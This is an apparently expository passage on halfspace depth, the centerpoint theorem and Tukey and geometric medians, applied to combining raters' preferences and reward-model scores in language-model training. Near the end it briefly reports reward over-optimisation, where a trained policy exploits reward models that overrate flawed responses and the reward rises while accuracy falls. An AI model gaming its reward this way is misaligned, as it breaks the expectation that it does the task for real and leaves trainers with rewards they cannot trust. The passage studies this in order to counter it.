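If an outcome in the plane has a halfspace depth of one third, no change to it can appeal to more than two thirds of the raters. The protection a Tukey median guarantees therefore depends on the depth that some point is certain to reach, however the raters are arranged.

### The centerpoint theorem

For any finite set of raters in d dimensions, some point has a depth of at least 1/(d + 1). This bound is one half on a line, one third in the plane and one quarter in three dimensions. A point this deep is called a *centerpoint*. According to *Caratheodory's Theorem in Depth* (2015), Rado proved the theorem for any number of dimensions in 1947, before Tukey's notion of depth appeared in 1975.

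Rado used Helly's theorem on convex sets, which are sets that contain the whole segment between any two of their points. If every d + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets in the family share a point.

To see why, suppose that any three of four convex sets in the plane share a point. Let p₁ be a point that lies in every set except perhaps the first, p₂ a point in every set except perhaps the second, and so on. Four points in the plane can always be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, because either one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three or the four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Suppose the segment from p₁ to p₂ crosses the segment from p₃ to p₄ at q. Both p₁ and p₂ lie in the third and fourth sets, so q does too. Both p₃ and p₄ lie in the first and second sets, so q lies in all four. The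 triangle case works the same way. Gallier's *Notes on Convex Sets, Polytopes, Polyhedra, Combinatorial Topology, Voronoi Diagrams* (2008) gives the general proof. In d dimensions, any d + 2 points can be split into two such groups (Radon's theorem), and induction extends the argument to larger families of sets.

The centerpoint theorem follows quickly, by an argument that *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) suggests may be the simplest of several. Call an open halfspace (one without its boundary) *large* if it contains more than d/(d + 1) of the raters. Any point that lies in every large halfspace is a centerpoint, because a point with depth below 1/(d + 1) lies in some closed halfspace that holds less than 1/(d + 1) of the raters. Everything outside that closed halfspace is then a large halfspace that doesn't contain the point.

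We still need to find a point that lies in every large halfspace. The convex hull of the raters in each such halfspace leaves out fewer than n/(d + 1) of the n raters. Any d + 1 of these hulls together leave out fewer than n raters, so at least one rater belongs to all of them. There are only finitely many hulls, so by Helly's theorem they all have a point in common. Each hull lies inside its halfspace, so this point lies in every large halfspace.

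Depth is a whole number of raters, so the bound rounds up. For any ten raters in the plane, there is always a point with at least four of them on each side of every line through it. In *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth*, Chan, Har-Peled and Jones (2021) put the greatest depth for n raters in d dimensions between n/(d + 1) and n/2, both rounded up. It can exceed the upper bound only if several raters share a point.

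No better bound holds for every arrangement of raters. Suppose d + 1 raters are at the corners of a simplex. Every point p in the simplex is a weighted average of the corners, so some corner v has a positive weight w in p. The points whose weight on v is at least w form a closed halfspace. It contains p and v but no other corner, because the other corners have zero weight on v. So p has a depth of at most 1/(d + 1). The earlier triangle of raters A, B and C, in which no point has a depth above 1/3, is the two-dimensional case. Placing the same number of raters at each corner gives the same bound for larger panels.

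### Opposition among ideal points

Suppose each point is a rater's ideal point and a trainer adopts outcome x. The raters who prefer an alternative y are those on y's side of the perpendicular bisector between x and y. The other side, including the bisector, is a closed halfspace that contains x, so it holds at least a share depth(x) of the raters. None of these raters prefers y, so the share who prefer y is at most 1 − depth(x).

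Some alternative always attracts exactly that share. Choose a closed halfspace that has x on its boundary and contains as few raters as possible. All the other raters lie strictly beyond the boundary. Now move the outcome from x straight across the boundary towards them, by less than twice the distance from the boundary to the nearest of them. All of these raters are then on the new outcome's side of the bisector, so they all prefer it. Hence

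largest share preferring some alternative to x = 1 − depth(x).

A Tukey median has the greatest depth, so it minimises the largest share of raters who prefer any single alternative. The min-max majority rule, also known as the Simpson–Kramer rule, chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. When each rater has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it in straight-line distance, this rule therefore selects the Tukey median. By the centerpoint theorem, at most d/(d + 1) of the raters can then prefer the same alternative to the Tukey median, where d is the number of dimensions.

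With A, B and C, opposition reaches that limit at every point in the triangle, because two of the three raters can unite against it. All three can unite against any point outside. Nehring and Puppe give an example in which the rule is more selective, with five raters at the corners of a pentagon. The diagonals enclose a smaller pentagon in the middle, where every point has a depth of 2/5, so at most three raters can unite against it. Points in the rest of the large pentagon have a depth of only 1/5, so four raters can unite against them. If the pentagon is regular, the inner region covers about 15% of its area.

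The bound counts all preferences equally, however slight. The alternative that the opposing majority prefers may be very close to x, and its supporters may barely notice the difference. A large potential majority against a point therefore does not prove serious dissatisfaction with it.

### Greenberg's theorem and short lists of options

The same threshold holds for many preferences that do not depend on straight-line distance. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, considered n people with continuous, convex preferences choosing from a closed, bounded, convex set of outcomes in m dimensions. Convex preferences are, roughly, those for which a mixture of two outcomes is at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose an adopted outcome is replaced only when at least q people prefer the same alternative. Greenberg proved that a stable outcome always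 exists if and only if q is greater than mn/(m + 1).

With 100 raters and two dimensions, a stable outcome is guaranteed only if overturning an outcome takes at least 67 raters. With ten dimensions, it must take at least 91. For ideal points, the centerpoint theorem proves that these thresholds are high enough, and the simplex shows that lower ones can fail. Greenberg's result also covers arbitrary convex preferences, but the stable outcome then need not be the Tukey median of the raters' favourites, and finding it can require much more information about what each rater wants.

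Greenberg also covered the case of a finite list of T options, where the threshold is (T − 1)/T of the voters. This case is relevant to training pipelines that choose from a few sampled responses instead of from all points in a space. With three responses, a cycle can leave each of them opposed by two thirds of the raters.

The min-max rule, also called Simpson's rule, can also choose badly on a short list. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) shows that when a group of voters all rank the same k candidates above the others, the rule is certain to elect one of them only if the group's share of the vote exceeds (k − 1)/k. Suppose 60% of raters rank three cautious responses above a reckless one, but split equally among three orderings of the cautious responses that form a cycle. The other 40% rank the reckless response first and split over the cautious ones in the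 same way. Each cautious response loses to another by two votes to one, while the reckless response loses to each of them by only 60% to 40%. The min-max rule therefore selects the reckless response, although 60% of raters rank it last. The list contains no compromise between the cautious responses that could unite those raters.

### Agreement among weight vectors

When the points are weight vectors, the combined vector m defines a reward used to choose between responses, so it is more useful to count how many raters agree with each choice than to compare m directly with other outcomes. Let z = φ(a) − φ(b) be the difference in features between responses a and b. The combined reward gives a the higher score when m·z > 0.

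Suppose m has depth t. The weight vectors θ with θ·z ≥ m·z form a closed halfspace that contains m, so at least a share t of the raters have vectors in it. For each of those raters, θ·z is positive, so they also prefer a. On every comparison that m decides, then, at least a share t of the raters favour the chosen response, by a reward gap at least as large as m's. This holds even for pairs of responses that no rater has seen.

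The centerpoint theorem guarantees a point with t of at least 1/(d + 1), but that point may be the origin. A reward whose weights are all zero gives every option the same score, so the guarantee then applies to no decisions. For example, suppose four raters have weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The origin has depth 1/2 and every other point has depth at most 1/4, so the origin is the only Tukey median.

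Choosing a different vector for these raters does not recover the guarantee of one third. If m has a positive first weight and two responses differ only in the first feature, the combined reward is higher for the response with more of that feature. One rater agrees with this ranking, one disagrees, and the other two are indifferent. A similar comparison exists for every other non-zero m, so no non-zero m guarantees agreement from more than a quarter of the raters.

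This problem cannot arise if all the weight vectors lie in one open halfspace, which means that some vector w has w·θ > 0 for every rater's weight vector θ. Every rater then welcomes a change in the features in the direction w. For example, if every rater puts positive weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness, they all welcome an equal improvement in both.

The guarantee then improves to 1/d. Rescaling each rater's weight vector w so that w·θ = 1 changes none of that rater's preferences and puts all the vectors on a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. By the centerpoint theorem, this surface contains a point c with a depth of at least 1/d among the raters. This point is not the origin, because c·θ = 1. By the earlier argument, at least 1/d of the raters agree with each choice made using c. If each of the d objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness when d = 3, has one rater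 who considers only that objective, no non-zero vector can guarantee more than 1/d.

With two features, 1/d is one half. Suppose three raters have weights (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the first number is the weight on helpfulness. When each pair is rescaled to add up to one, the weights on helpfulness are 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3, and their median is 1/2. The median weights, (1/2, 1/2), give a reward of 3.5 to a response with features (5, 2) and 3 to one with features (2, 4). The first two raters also prefer the first response. For an odd number of raters, a majority always prefers the response with the higher reward under the median weights, so the cycles that affect ideal points in the plane do not arise here.

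A few raters outside the halfspace weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. If their share is ε, a trainer can find c from the other raters, and at least (1 − ε)/d of all raters will agree with each choice. This share is larger than 1/(d + 1) whenever ε is below 1/(d + 1). With two features and 10% of raters outside, the guaranteed share is 45% instead of 33%, but the excluded 10% have no influence on the reward.

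### How the guarantee shrinks with dimension

The table shows what the theorems guarantee for any arrangement of the raters. The last column applies the general bound of 1/(d + 1) to a panel of 100 raters and rounds up.

| Dimensions (d) | Depth that always exists | Largest possible opposition to a Tukey median | Agreement when all weight vectors share an open halfspace | Raters guaranteed out of 100 |
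|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% | 34 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 20% | 17 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 1% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues describe the minority that a centerpoint guarantees as "respectable", which is fair in two or three dimensions but not in a hundred. Once d + 1 reaches the number of raters, the guaranteed minority is a single rater. Every rater's own point already has at least that depth, so the guarantee is no longer a reason to prefer a central point to any individual's opinion.

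The limit comes from the geometry, so choosing a different point cannot avoid it. If n points are in general position, meaning without special alignments, and n is at most d + 1, they form the corners of a simplex, and every point in the simplex has a depth of exactly 1/n. This applies to three AI judges who score four or five attributes. It also applies to 1,000 annotators whose weight vectors have 4,096 coordinates, as they might if the features came from inside a language model. For any combined reward in the second case, one can construct a comparison on which at most one annotator agrees with it.

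That comparison may never occur in practice. If the responses that a model actually produces differ along only k directions in feature space, the other directions do not affect any choice. A trainer can then project the weight vectors onto those k directions before taking the median, and the bound depends on k. The same applies to ideal points. The system by Chen and colleagues builds every ideal point from K shared prototypes, so all the ideal points lie on a surface of at most K − 1 dimensions, and some point has a depth of at least 1/K however many dimensions the full space has. With five prototypes, opposition to the Tukey median cannot exceed 80%. These gains are only as reliable as the simplified model, because the count omits any disagreement that the prototypes miss.

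### Populations with a better centre

The simplex is an extreme arrangement, and many populations have a much deeper centre. The best common case is central symmetry, where each rater at c + v has a counterpart at c − v. Every closed halfspace containing c includes at least one member of each pair, so c has a depth of at least 1/2, and no majority can jointly oppose it as an outcome. If the points are weight vectors and c is not the origin, at least half the raters agree with each choice made using c.

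A majority-rule equilibrium does not require exact symmetry of positions. McKelvey and colleagues extended Plott's pairing condition to continuous populations. They proved that a point x is a majority-rule equilibrium if and only if, for every cone with its tip at x, the share of voters who want to move into the cone equals the share who want to move into the opposite cone. When raters have ideal points, only the directions from x to those points have to balance, so the raters on one side can be close to x and those on the other side far away.

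Caplin and Nalebuff replaced symmetry with a much weaker assumption. They gave conditions under which, in any number of dimensions, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean of the voters' ideal points. In Nehring and Puppe's statement of the result, the density of ideal points only has to be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions satisfy this condition. The mean then has a depth of at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, so at most 63.2% of the population can prefer any given alternative to it.

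The bound of 1/e comes from a one-dimensional problem. The share of a population in a halfspace depends only on how the population is spread along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A theorem by Prékopa, on which Caplin and Nalebuff's proof relies, implies that a log-concave density remains log-concave when projected onto that direction. The bound then follows because a log-concave density on a line always has at least 1/e of its mass on each side of its mean. This bound cannot be improved, since the exponential density e^(−s), for s ≥ 0, has a mean of 1 and exactly 1/e of its mass above the mean.

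For uniform populations, the bound follows from an older result, Grünbaum's inequality. If a halfspace contains the centre of mass of a convex region in d dimensions, it contains at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the region's volume. In a triangle, a line through the centre of mass parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with 2/3 of the height and 4/9 of the area, which is the lowest share possible in two dimensions. The minimum is 27/64 in three dimensions and falls towards 1/e as the number of dimensions grows. Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem can be seen as extending this inequality to populations of uneven density.

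A log-concave density has a single central mass and thin tails, so the assumption rules out a population split into separate camps. If three equal camps gather tightly around A, B and C, close to two thirds of the raters can unite against the mean. With d + 1 camps at the corners of a simplex, opposition to any point comes close to d/(d + 1) again. The 64% result therefore helps least when raters are polarised, which is when a trainer most needs a fair compromise. The result also supports the mean as much as the median. Nehring and Puppe note that the two must be close together in log-concave populations, so a trainer who is confident about the population's shape and not worried about corrupted data gains little from the median's lower opposition.

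These results also describe whole populations, and a small sample can look very different. Suppose 100 raters are drawn from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions. The population's centre has a depth of 1/2, so no majority of the population opposes it. But the 100 sampled points lie on a 99-dimensional hyperplane that almost certainly misses the centre. Moving the outcome from the centre to the nearest point on that hyperplane brings it closer to all 100 raters, so the sample unanimously opposes the population's centre. Sample shares are reliably close to population shares in all halfspaces at once only when there are many more raters than dimensions, with a typical error of around √(d/n) for n raters in d dimensions.

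### When raters reveal only their favourite outcomes

The results for ideal points have so far mostly assumed that straight-line distance describes every rater's preferences. Nehring and Puppe study an evaluator who knows each person's favourite outcome but does not know how that person compares the others. Their model gives a rater with ideal point a the utility

u(x) = −(x − a)ᵀ Q (x − a),

where the matrix Q determines how much departures along each axis matter and how they interact. The rater is indifferent among outcomes on the same ellipse around a. Straight-line distance is the special case in which the ellipses are circles.

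The evaluator considers a set of probability distributions over the unknown matrices. To compare x with y, the evaluator finds the lowest expected number of votes for each across these distributions, and the option with the higher minimum wins. An optimistic evaluator who compared the highest expected numbers instead would pick the same winner, because the votes for x and y add up to the number of raters. An outcome that wins or ties every such comparison is an *ex-ante Condorcet winner*, a Condorcet winner judged before the full preferences are known.

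If the evaluator assumes nothing else, the method can choose a point away from what most raters want. Suppose two raters share the ideal point x, while many others have separate ideal points clustered some distance away, with no three of the points on one line. For almost any rater in the cluster, some matrix makes x better than a given alternative, so the evaluator can't be sure that the rater would vote against x. The only certain votes are the two for x and at most one for any alternative, so x wins.

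Nehring and Puppe avoid this result by assuming symmetry, which means that the evaluator holds the same beliefs about Q for every rater, whatever the rater's ideal point. The matrices may still differ between raters, provided the evaluator has no advance reason to expect a difference. The evaluator must also regard every matrix as possible. Under these assumptions, ex-ante Condorcet winners always exist, and every one is a Tukey median. When several points tie for the greatest depth, the winners are a subset of those points that Nehring and Puppe call strict Tukey medians. Whether this subset can ever exclude a Tukey median is an open question.

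Halfspace depth is relevant because symmetric beliefs lead to the same majority comparisons as the simpler case where all raters share one unknown matrix. With a shared matrix, a flat boundary through the midpoint between x and y separates the raters who prefer x from those who prefer y. Changing the matrix tilts the boundary. Since the evaluator does not know the tilt, x is guaranteed only the votes it gets under the worst tilt, much as halfspace depth takes the minimum over all directions. In the example with the cluster, an alternative slightly closer to the cluster than x is now guaranteed at least three votes, so x loses.

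The symmetry assumption may be wrong for people who rate AI responses. Those who want a very cautious assistant may object more strongly to losing caution than those who want a frank one object to losing frankness, and an evaluator who knows this should not hold the same beliefs about both groups. The theorem also requires each rater's favourite outcome, whereas annotators usually compare pairs of responses. It fits more naturally where users directly choose an assistant's position on scales for length, formality or caution.

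Nehring and Puppe also measure how large a majority could oppose the Tukey median when the evaluator has some information about the matrices. If the median has depth t, an alternative can attract at most a share 1 − t of the raters, against at least t for the median. Enlarging the original panel by a share 1 − 2t, with all the new raters supporting the median, is therefore enough to make it unbeaten. This takes one extra rater for A, B and C, and an increase of at most 26.4% for a log-concave population.

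More information can still change the best choice. In the earlier paper *Condorcet Solutions in Frugal Models of Budget Allocation*, Nehring and Puppe show that if preferences are separable, the same approach selects the point with the smallest total city-block distance to the raters' favourites. This point is the coordinate-wise median whenever the attributes can vary freely.

Nehring and Puppe favour the geometric median if the evaluator knows that straight-line distance describes every rater's preferences. They choose the outcome that maximises the sum of the raters' utilities after applying the same transformation to each. When all the ideal points lie on a line, the result should be the ordinary median, since that is the Condorcet winner. The transformation must therefore turn squared distance into plain distance, and the geometric median minimises the sum of distances. In their view,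 the Tukey median wastes information about how far away each rater is, because it uses only which side of each boundary the rater is on.

Nehring and Puppe's argument depends on adding up distances across people. Suppose five raters have the ideal point (−10, 0), five have (10, 0) and one has (0, −6). The geometric median is close to (0, −1). Ten of the eleven raters would prefer (0, 0), which is a Tukey median and can face at most six opponents. But moving there would bring each of those ten only about 0.05 units closer to their ideal point, while the eleventh would end up about 1 unit further away. The geometric median is the better compromise if a unit of distance matters equally to everyone. However, Nehring and Puppe also criticise other approaches for relying on a common scale of welfare, and a trainer without such a scale has a reason to keep counting raters instead.

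## Computing a median and placing it in a training pipeline

The choice between the geometric and the Tukey median also depends on what a trainer can compute. A short loop finds the geometric median of the scores from a panel of AI judges in microseconds. The time needed to compute an exact Tukey median grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### The Weiszfeld iteration

In two or more dimensions, no general formula gives the geometric median, so software approaches it by repeated averaging. The method, which Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937, uses the balance of pulls described earlier. If z is the geometric median and no rater's point coincides with it, the unit pulls towards the raters cancel:

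(x₁ − z)/|x₁ − z| + … + (xₙ − z)/|xₙ − z| = 0.

Rearranging this gives

z = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1/|xᵢ − z|.

The geometric median is therefore a weighted average of the raters' points in which distant raters count for less. The weights depend on z, which is unknown, so the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Start at the mean.
2. Give each rater a weight of one divided by the distance from the current point.
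3. Move to the weighted average of the raters' points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point moves by less than a chosen tolerance.

The table shows the first three moves for A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 6).

| Moves made | Current point | Distance to A | Distance to B and to C | A's share of the weight | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 44% | 11.77 |
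| 1 | (1.68, 1.68) | 2.37 | 4.64 | 49% | 11.64 |
| 2 | (1.52, 1.52) | 2.14 | 4.73 | 52% | 11.61 |
| 3 | (1.43, 1.43) | 2.02 | 4.79 | 54% | 11.60 |

The point moves towards the geometric median at (1.27, 1.27). Near the end, each move removes about a third of the remaining error, and after ten moves both coordinates are within 0.01 of the median's. The remaining error is then about twice the length of the last move, so the tolerance should be smaller than the accuracy the trainer needs.

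Stopping after a fixed number of moves is risky when a score is wildly wrong. If B's score of 6 becomes 600, the iteration starts at (200, 2), and after three moves the helpfulness score is still about 35, compared with 1.73 at the geometric median. Starting at the coordinate-wise median would avoid this, but here that point is the same as A's scores, so its distance from A is zero and the weight formula divides by zero. Acharya and colleagues replace any distance below a small threshold with the threshold itself. They estimate that the computation takes microseconds for up to 20 judges and five attributes, while each judge takes seconds to read and score a response.

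### Why exact Tukey medians become infeasible

An exact Tukey median must satisfy a condition for every way of dividing the raters with a flat boundary. In d dimensions, d raters are enough to determine such a boundary. Fifty raters therefore define 1,225 lines in the plane and about 10 billion boundaries in ten dimensions. With 200 raters, the ten-dimensional count rises to about 2 × 10¹⁶.

Chan and colleagues treat the search as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and avoid listing all the constraints. Their algorithm takes expected time of order nᵈ⁻¹ + n log n for n raters in d dimensions. With 50 raters in ten dimensions, the first term is about 2 × 10¹⁵, before multiplying by a constant that usually grows exponentially with the dimension. They also give reasons to think that no exact method is much faster in three or more dimensions. Acharya and colleagues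 describe the problem as NP-hard from three dimensions upwards, but Chan and colleagues' algorithm takes time of order only n² in three dimensions, and the problem becomes intractable as the number of dimensions grows.

### Approximate centerpoints

Faster methods return a point of lower depth, and most of them use Radon points. Radon's theorem splits any d + 2 points into two groups whose convex hulls meet, and a Radon point is a point that lies in both hulls. Solving a small system of linear equations finds one. For A, B, C and a fourth rater at (6, 6), the Radon point is (3, 3), where the diagonals of the square cross. Any halfspace that contains a Radon point also contains at least one point from each group, so it contains at least two of the d + 2 points.

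The iterated method draws random groups of d + 2 raters, replaces each group with its Radon point, and repeats this on the new points. Suppose a halfspace holds a share p of the current points. A new point can fall in that halfspace only if at least two members of its group were there, which has a probability of at most (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 × p². In ten dimensions, this is 66p², so a share of 1% falls to at most 0.66%, then 0.29%, then 0.05%, and the halfspace soon empties. A share above 1/66 need not shrink, which is why the guaranteed depth is of order 1/d² instead of 1/d.

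*Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* (da Fonseca and Dutta, 2026) compares the main versions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the original method takes time of order d⁹, and a later version by Har-Peled and Jones takes order d⁷. Both ensure that every point in the final round is central. Da Fonseca and Dutta need only one central point, so about log² d rounds are enough, and the time falls to order d⁶ with standard linear algebra. Their guaranteed depth is about a quarter of Har-Peled and Jones's.

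Dutta and Pisula earlier obtained greater depth by splitting larger groups into more than two parts whose convex hulls all share a point. Any halfspace containing that point contains at least one rater from every part. Finding such a point requires a linear program, and the method solves about d³ of them. The new analysis by da Fonseca and Dutta reduces the number to about d² for the same depth.

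The table converts these guarantees into raters for panels in ten dimensions, taking the accuracy parameter ε as close to zero.

| Method | Guaranteed depth | Raters out of 50 | Raters out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centerpoint | 1/(d + 1) | 5 | 910 |
| Original iterated Radon points | 2/(3e(d + 1)(d + 2)) | 1 | 19 |
| Har-Peled and Jones | (1 − ε)/(d + 2)² | 1 | About 70 |
| Da Fonseca and Dutta, Radon points | (1 − ε)/(4(d + 1)(d + 2)) | 1 | About 19 |
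| Dutta and Pisula | Order 1/(d log d log log d) | Constant not stated | Constant not stated |

For 50 raters, a guarantee of one rater is worthless, because every rater's own point already meets it. The algorithm by da Fonseca and Dutta returns an arbitrary member of the panel whenever there are at most 4(d + 1)(d + 2) raters, which is 528 in ten dimensions. If the missing constant for Dutta and Pisula were one, their method would guarantee three raters out of 50, but nothing establishes that value. These algorithms are meant for large crowds, so with a small panel a trainer would do better to compute the geometric median and measure its depth, or to reduce the number of dimensions, since an exact centerpoint in two dimensions guarantees 17 raters out of 50.

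### Turning a median of scores into a reward

A training pipeline can use a median to combine several raters' score vectors for a single response. Acharya and colleagues do this with AI judges, but to evaluate responses rather than to train a model. The method assumes that all the judges score the same attributes on a common scale. It discards information about how much the judges disagree, so a response that every judge scores (3, 3) can get the same result as one on which their scores differ sharply.

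A median can also discard the only informative judge. If two of three judges give every response the same score vector, all three main medians equal that vector, whatever the third judge reports. This is a problem for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If every response has the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. A mean would preserve the differences the third judge found, at a third of their size.

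In a study of marking student work, no method was clearly best either. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared ways of combining marks from three AI models on 608 test items. The median matched the human mark exactly most often, but a weighted mean had the smallest errors. Exact matches favour the median because averages are rarely whole numbers. Every method's marks were too low by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 marks because the models shared the same bias.

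A median of score vectors is still a vector, but reinforcement learning needs a single number. A common solution is a weighted sum, but the result can depend on whether the scores are summed before or after taking the median. If the reward is helpfulness plus harmlessness, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 6 and 6, and their ordinary median is 6. Taking the geometric median before adding its coordinates gives 2.54, and doing the same with the coordinate-wise median gives 0.

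If the weights are fixed in advance, it is better to compute each rater's weighted total first and use the median total as the reward. At least half the raters then have totals at or above the reward, and at least half have totals at or below it. If a trainer instead takes the weighted sum of the coordinates of a median vector with depth t, only a share t of the raters is guaranteed on each side, which can be as low as 1/(d + 1). A median vector is more useful when the weights vary between users, or when the reward treats attributes separately, for example by giving no credit for helpfulness unless harmlessness reaches 3.

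### When the median is not an available response

A median of ideal points describes an outcome the model is supposed to produce, whereas scores and weights do not have to match any real response. Often no available response has exactly the median's properties, so the trainer has to choose the nearest one.

The majority bound still holds after this step, provided the trainer measures distance the same way the raters do. Let m be the median, with depth t, and let y be the available response nearest to it. For any other available response z, m lies on y's side of the perpendicular bisector between y and z, or on the bisector itself. That side, including the bisector, is a closed halfspace containing m, so it holds at least a share t of the raters, and none of them prefers z to y. Therefore, for each other available response, at most a share 1 − t of the raters prefer it to y. A larger share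 may prefer some unavailable outcome, but the model cannot produce it.

In the three-rater example, suppose the only available responses are (0, 0) and (3.5, 3.5). The mean, (2, 2), is nearer to (3.5, 3.5), which wins two votes to one, while the geometric median, (1.27, 1.27), is nearer to the losing response, (0, 0). The mean and the geometric median both have a depth of 1/3, so both results are consistent with the bound.

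The bound can fail completely if the trainer measures distance differently than the raters do. Suppose all the raters have their ideal point at (0, 0), and the available responses are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Every rater prefers (0, 1), which is closer. If the trainer's software weights the second attribute ten times as heavily, it computes a distance of 10 for (0, 1) and 3 for (3, 0), so the trainer picks (3, 0).

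When there are only a few responses, direct votes can offer a stronger guarantee than a centerpoint. Greenberg's result implies that any three responses include one for which at most two thirds of the raters prefer any single alternative. Choosing the response nearest to a centerpoint in ten dimensions guarantees only that this share is at most ten elevenths. A trainer who has every rater's ideal point can calculate all the votes without asking the raters more questions.

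### Fitted reward weights

A median of weight vectors directly defines a reward as a weighted sum of features, so it needs no extra rule. The trainer computes it once, before the final stage of training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the coordinate-wise median of the raters' fitted weights and finds the best policy for that median.

The approach assumes that one set of features describes what every rater cares about, that rewards are linear in those features, and that every rater's weight vector is scaled by the same rule. It also needs enough answers from each rater. Five comparisons cannot determine the direction of a ten-dimensional weight vector, so the fitting procedure uses a default, which typically pulls undetermined weights towards zero. If most raters never saw a comparison that tested humour, most of their fitted weights on humour will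 be close to zero, and so will the humour weight in the coordinate-wise median. The median limits the influence of a few bad estimates, but it cannot correct an error that most of the estimates share.

Even with perfect estimates, a single vector does not show how the raters are divided. If 49 raters put a weight of +1 on humour, 49 put −1 and two put 0, the coordinate-wise median is 0. Humour then has no effect on the reward, although 98 of the 100 raters care about it.

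### Outputs of several reward models

A trainer can also fit several reward models to the same task and combine their outputs. Each model usually gives one number per response, so the ordinary median is enough. A multivariate median is relevant only if each model scores several attributes.

The models' scores need a common scale before they are combined. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, adjust each judge's scale and offset on separate data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains five reward models and rescales each by a running mean and standard deviation. Rescaling by a running mean and standard deviation can weaken a median's protection against extreme scores. If 99 of a model's last 100 scores vary by about 1 and the other is 600, the standard deviation rises to about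 60. The model's ordinary scores become almost identical after rescaling, so it can no longer help distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Medians seem to be rare in reward-model ensembles. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports results for the mean and for a rule that lowers the reward when the models disagree. A third common rule uses the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

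combined reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

A large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If three models score a response 5, 5 and 1, the mean is 3.67, the lowest score is 1, and β = 1 gives 2.06. The median is 5, which is above the mean, so no positive value of β produces it.

Reinforcement learning gives trainers a reason to prefer the cautious rules, because it searches for responses with high rewards, including bad ones that the reward models overrate. If two models overrate a flawed response and the third correctly gives it a 1, the median discards the only accurate score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that taking the lowest score prevents this over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. The median needs most of the models to be right. But a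 broken model that always gives very low scores determines the result under the lowest-score rule, while it has little effect on the median if most of the models are sound.

No such rule removes an error that all the models share. If every model adds the same bonus for length, the mean, the median and the lowest score all rise by that bonus. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, so detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. They also show that the mean of J models with an average error correlation of ρ is only as precise as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. Averaging five models with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore about as precise as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

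*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit in practice. It used the average judgement of four language models as the reward. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but with longer training it kept rising while accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell.

### Gradients from separate objectives

Training changes a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction that raises the reward fastest. If each objective has its own gradient, a trainer could update the parameters along the geometric median of these gradients. This would limit the effect of one faulty gradient, but it could also sacrifice a legitimate objective.

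Suppose two objectives have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (−1, 1). A small step along v changes an objective with gradient g by an amount proportional to v·g. The geometric median is (1, 0), because two of the three gradients equal it, and moving along it makes the third objective worse. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, which here is (0.2, 0.4) and improves all three objectives equally.

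With only two objectives, the geometric median does not choose a direction, because every point between the two gradients has the same total distance to them. The Tukey median does not normally choose one either. A language model has far more parameters than objectives, so the gradients normally form the corners of a simplex, and every point in it has the same depth.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reports that MGDA takes on the order of n²d operations for n objectives and d parameters, and describes this as prohibitive when d is in the billions. A geometric median takes about as much computation, because it requires the distances between the gradients. Once the trainer has those distances, the Weiszfeld iteration adds little.

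The closest existing use is in federated training, where several parties train copies of a model on their own data. *FedEAT* (2025) takes the geometric median of the parameters they send back, to limit the effect of malicious or noisy participants. An unusual result is reasonable cause for suspicion in that setting because all the parties are trying to learn the same model, but an unusual gradient from a separate objective may reflect a real conflict between objectives.

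### What multi-reward methods do instead

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as an engineering choice between weighted sums, constraints and separate normalisation of each reward. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that a plain sum loses information in GRPO, because responses with the same total get the same training signal even if they earned it on different objectives. *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each reward within the group before adding them. Suppose one response in ten earns a correctness reward and five in ten earn a format reward. A response with only the correctness reward then scores 3 − 1 = 2, while one with only the format reward scores −0.33 + 1 = 0.67.

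Adding normalised rewards still counts overlapping rewards more than once. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that if three rewards have equal weights and two of them have a correlation of 0.8, those two have an effective weight of 1.34 each and the third has a weight of 1. The paper's method removes the correlation before adding the rewards. With three rewards, this raised the average training reward by 3.8% over *GDPO* but did not improve accuracy on new tasks.

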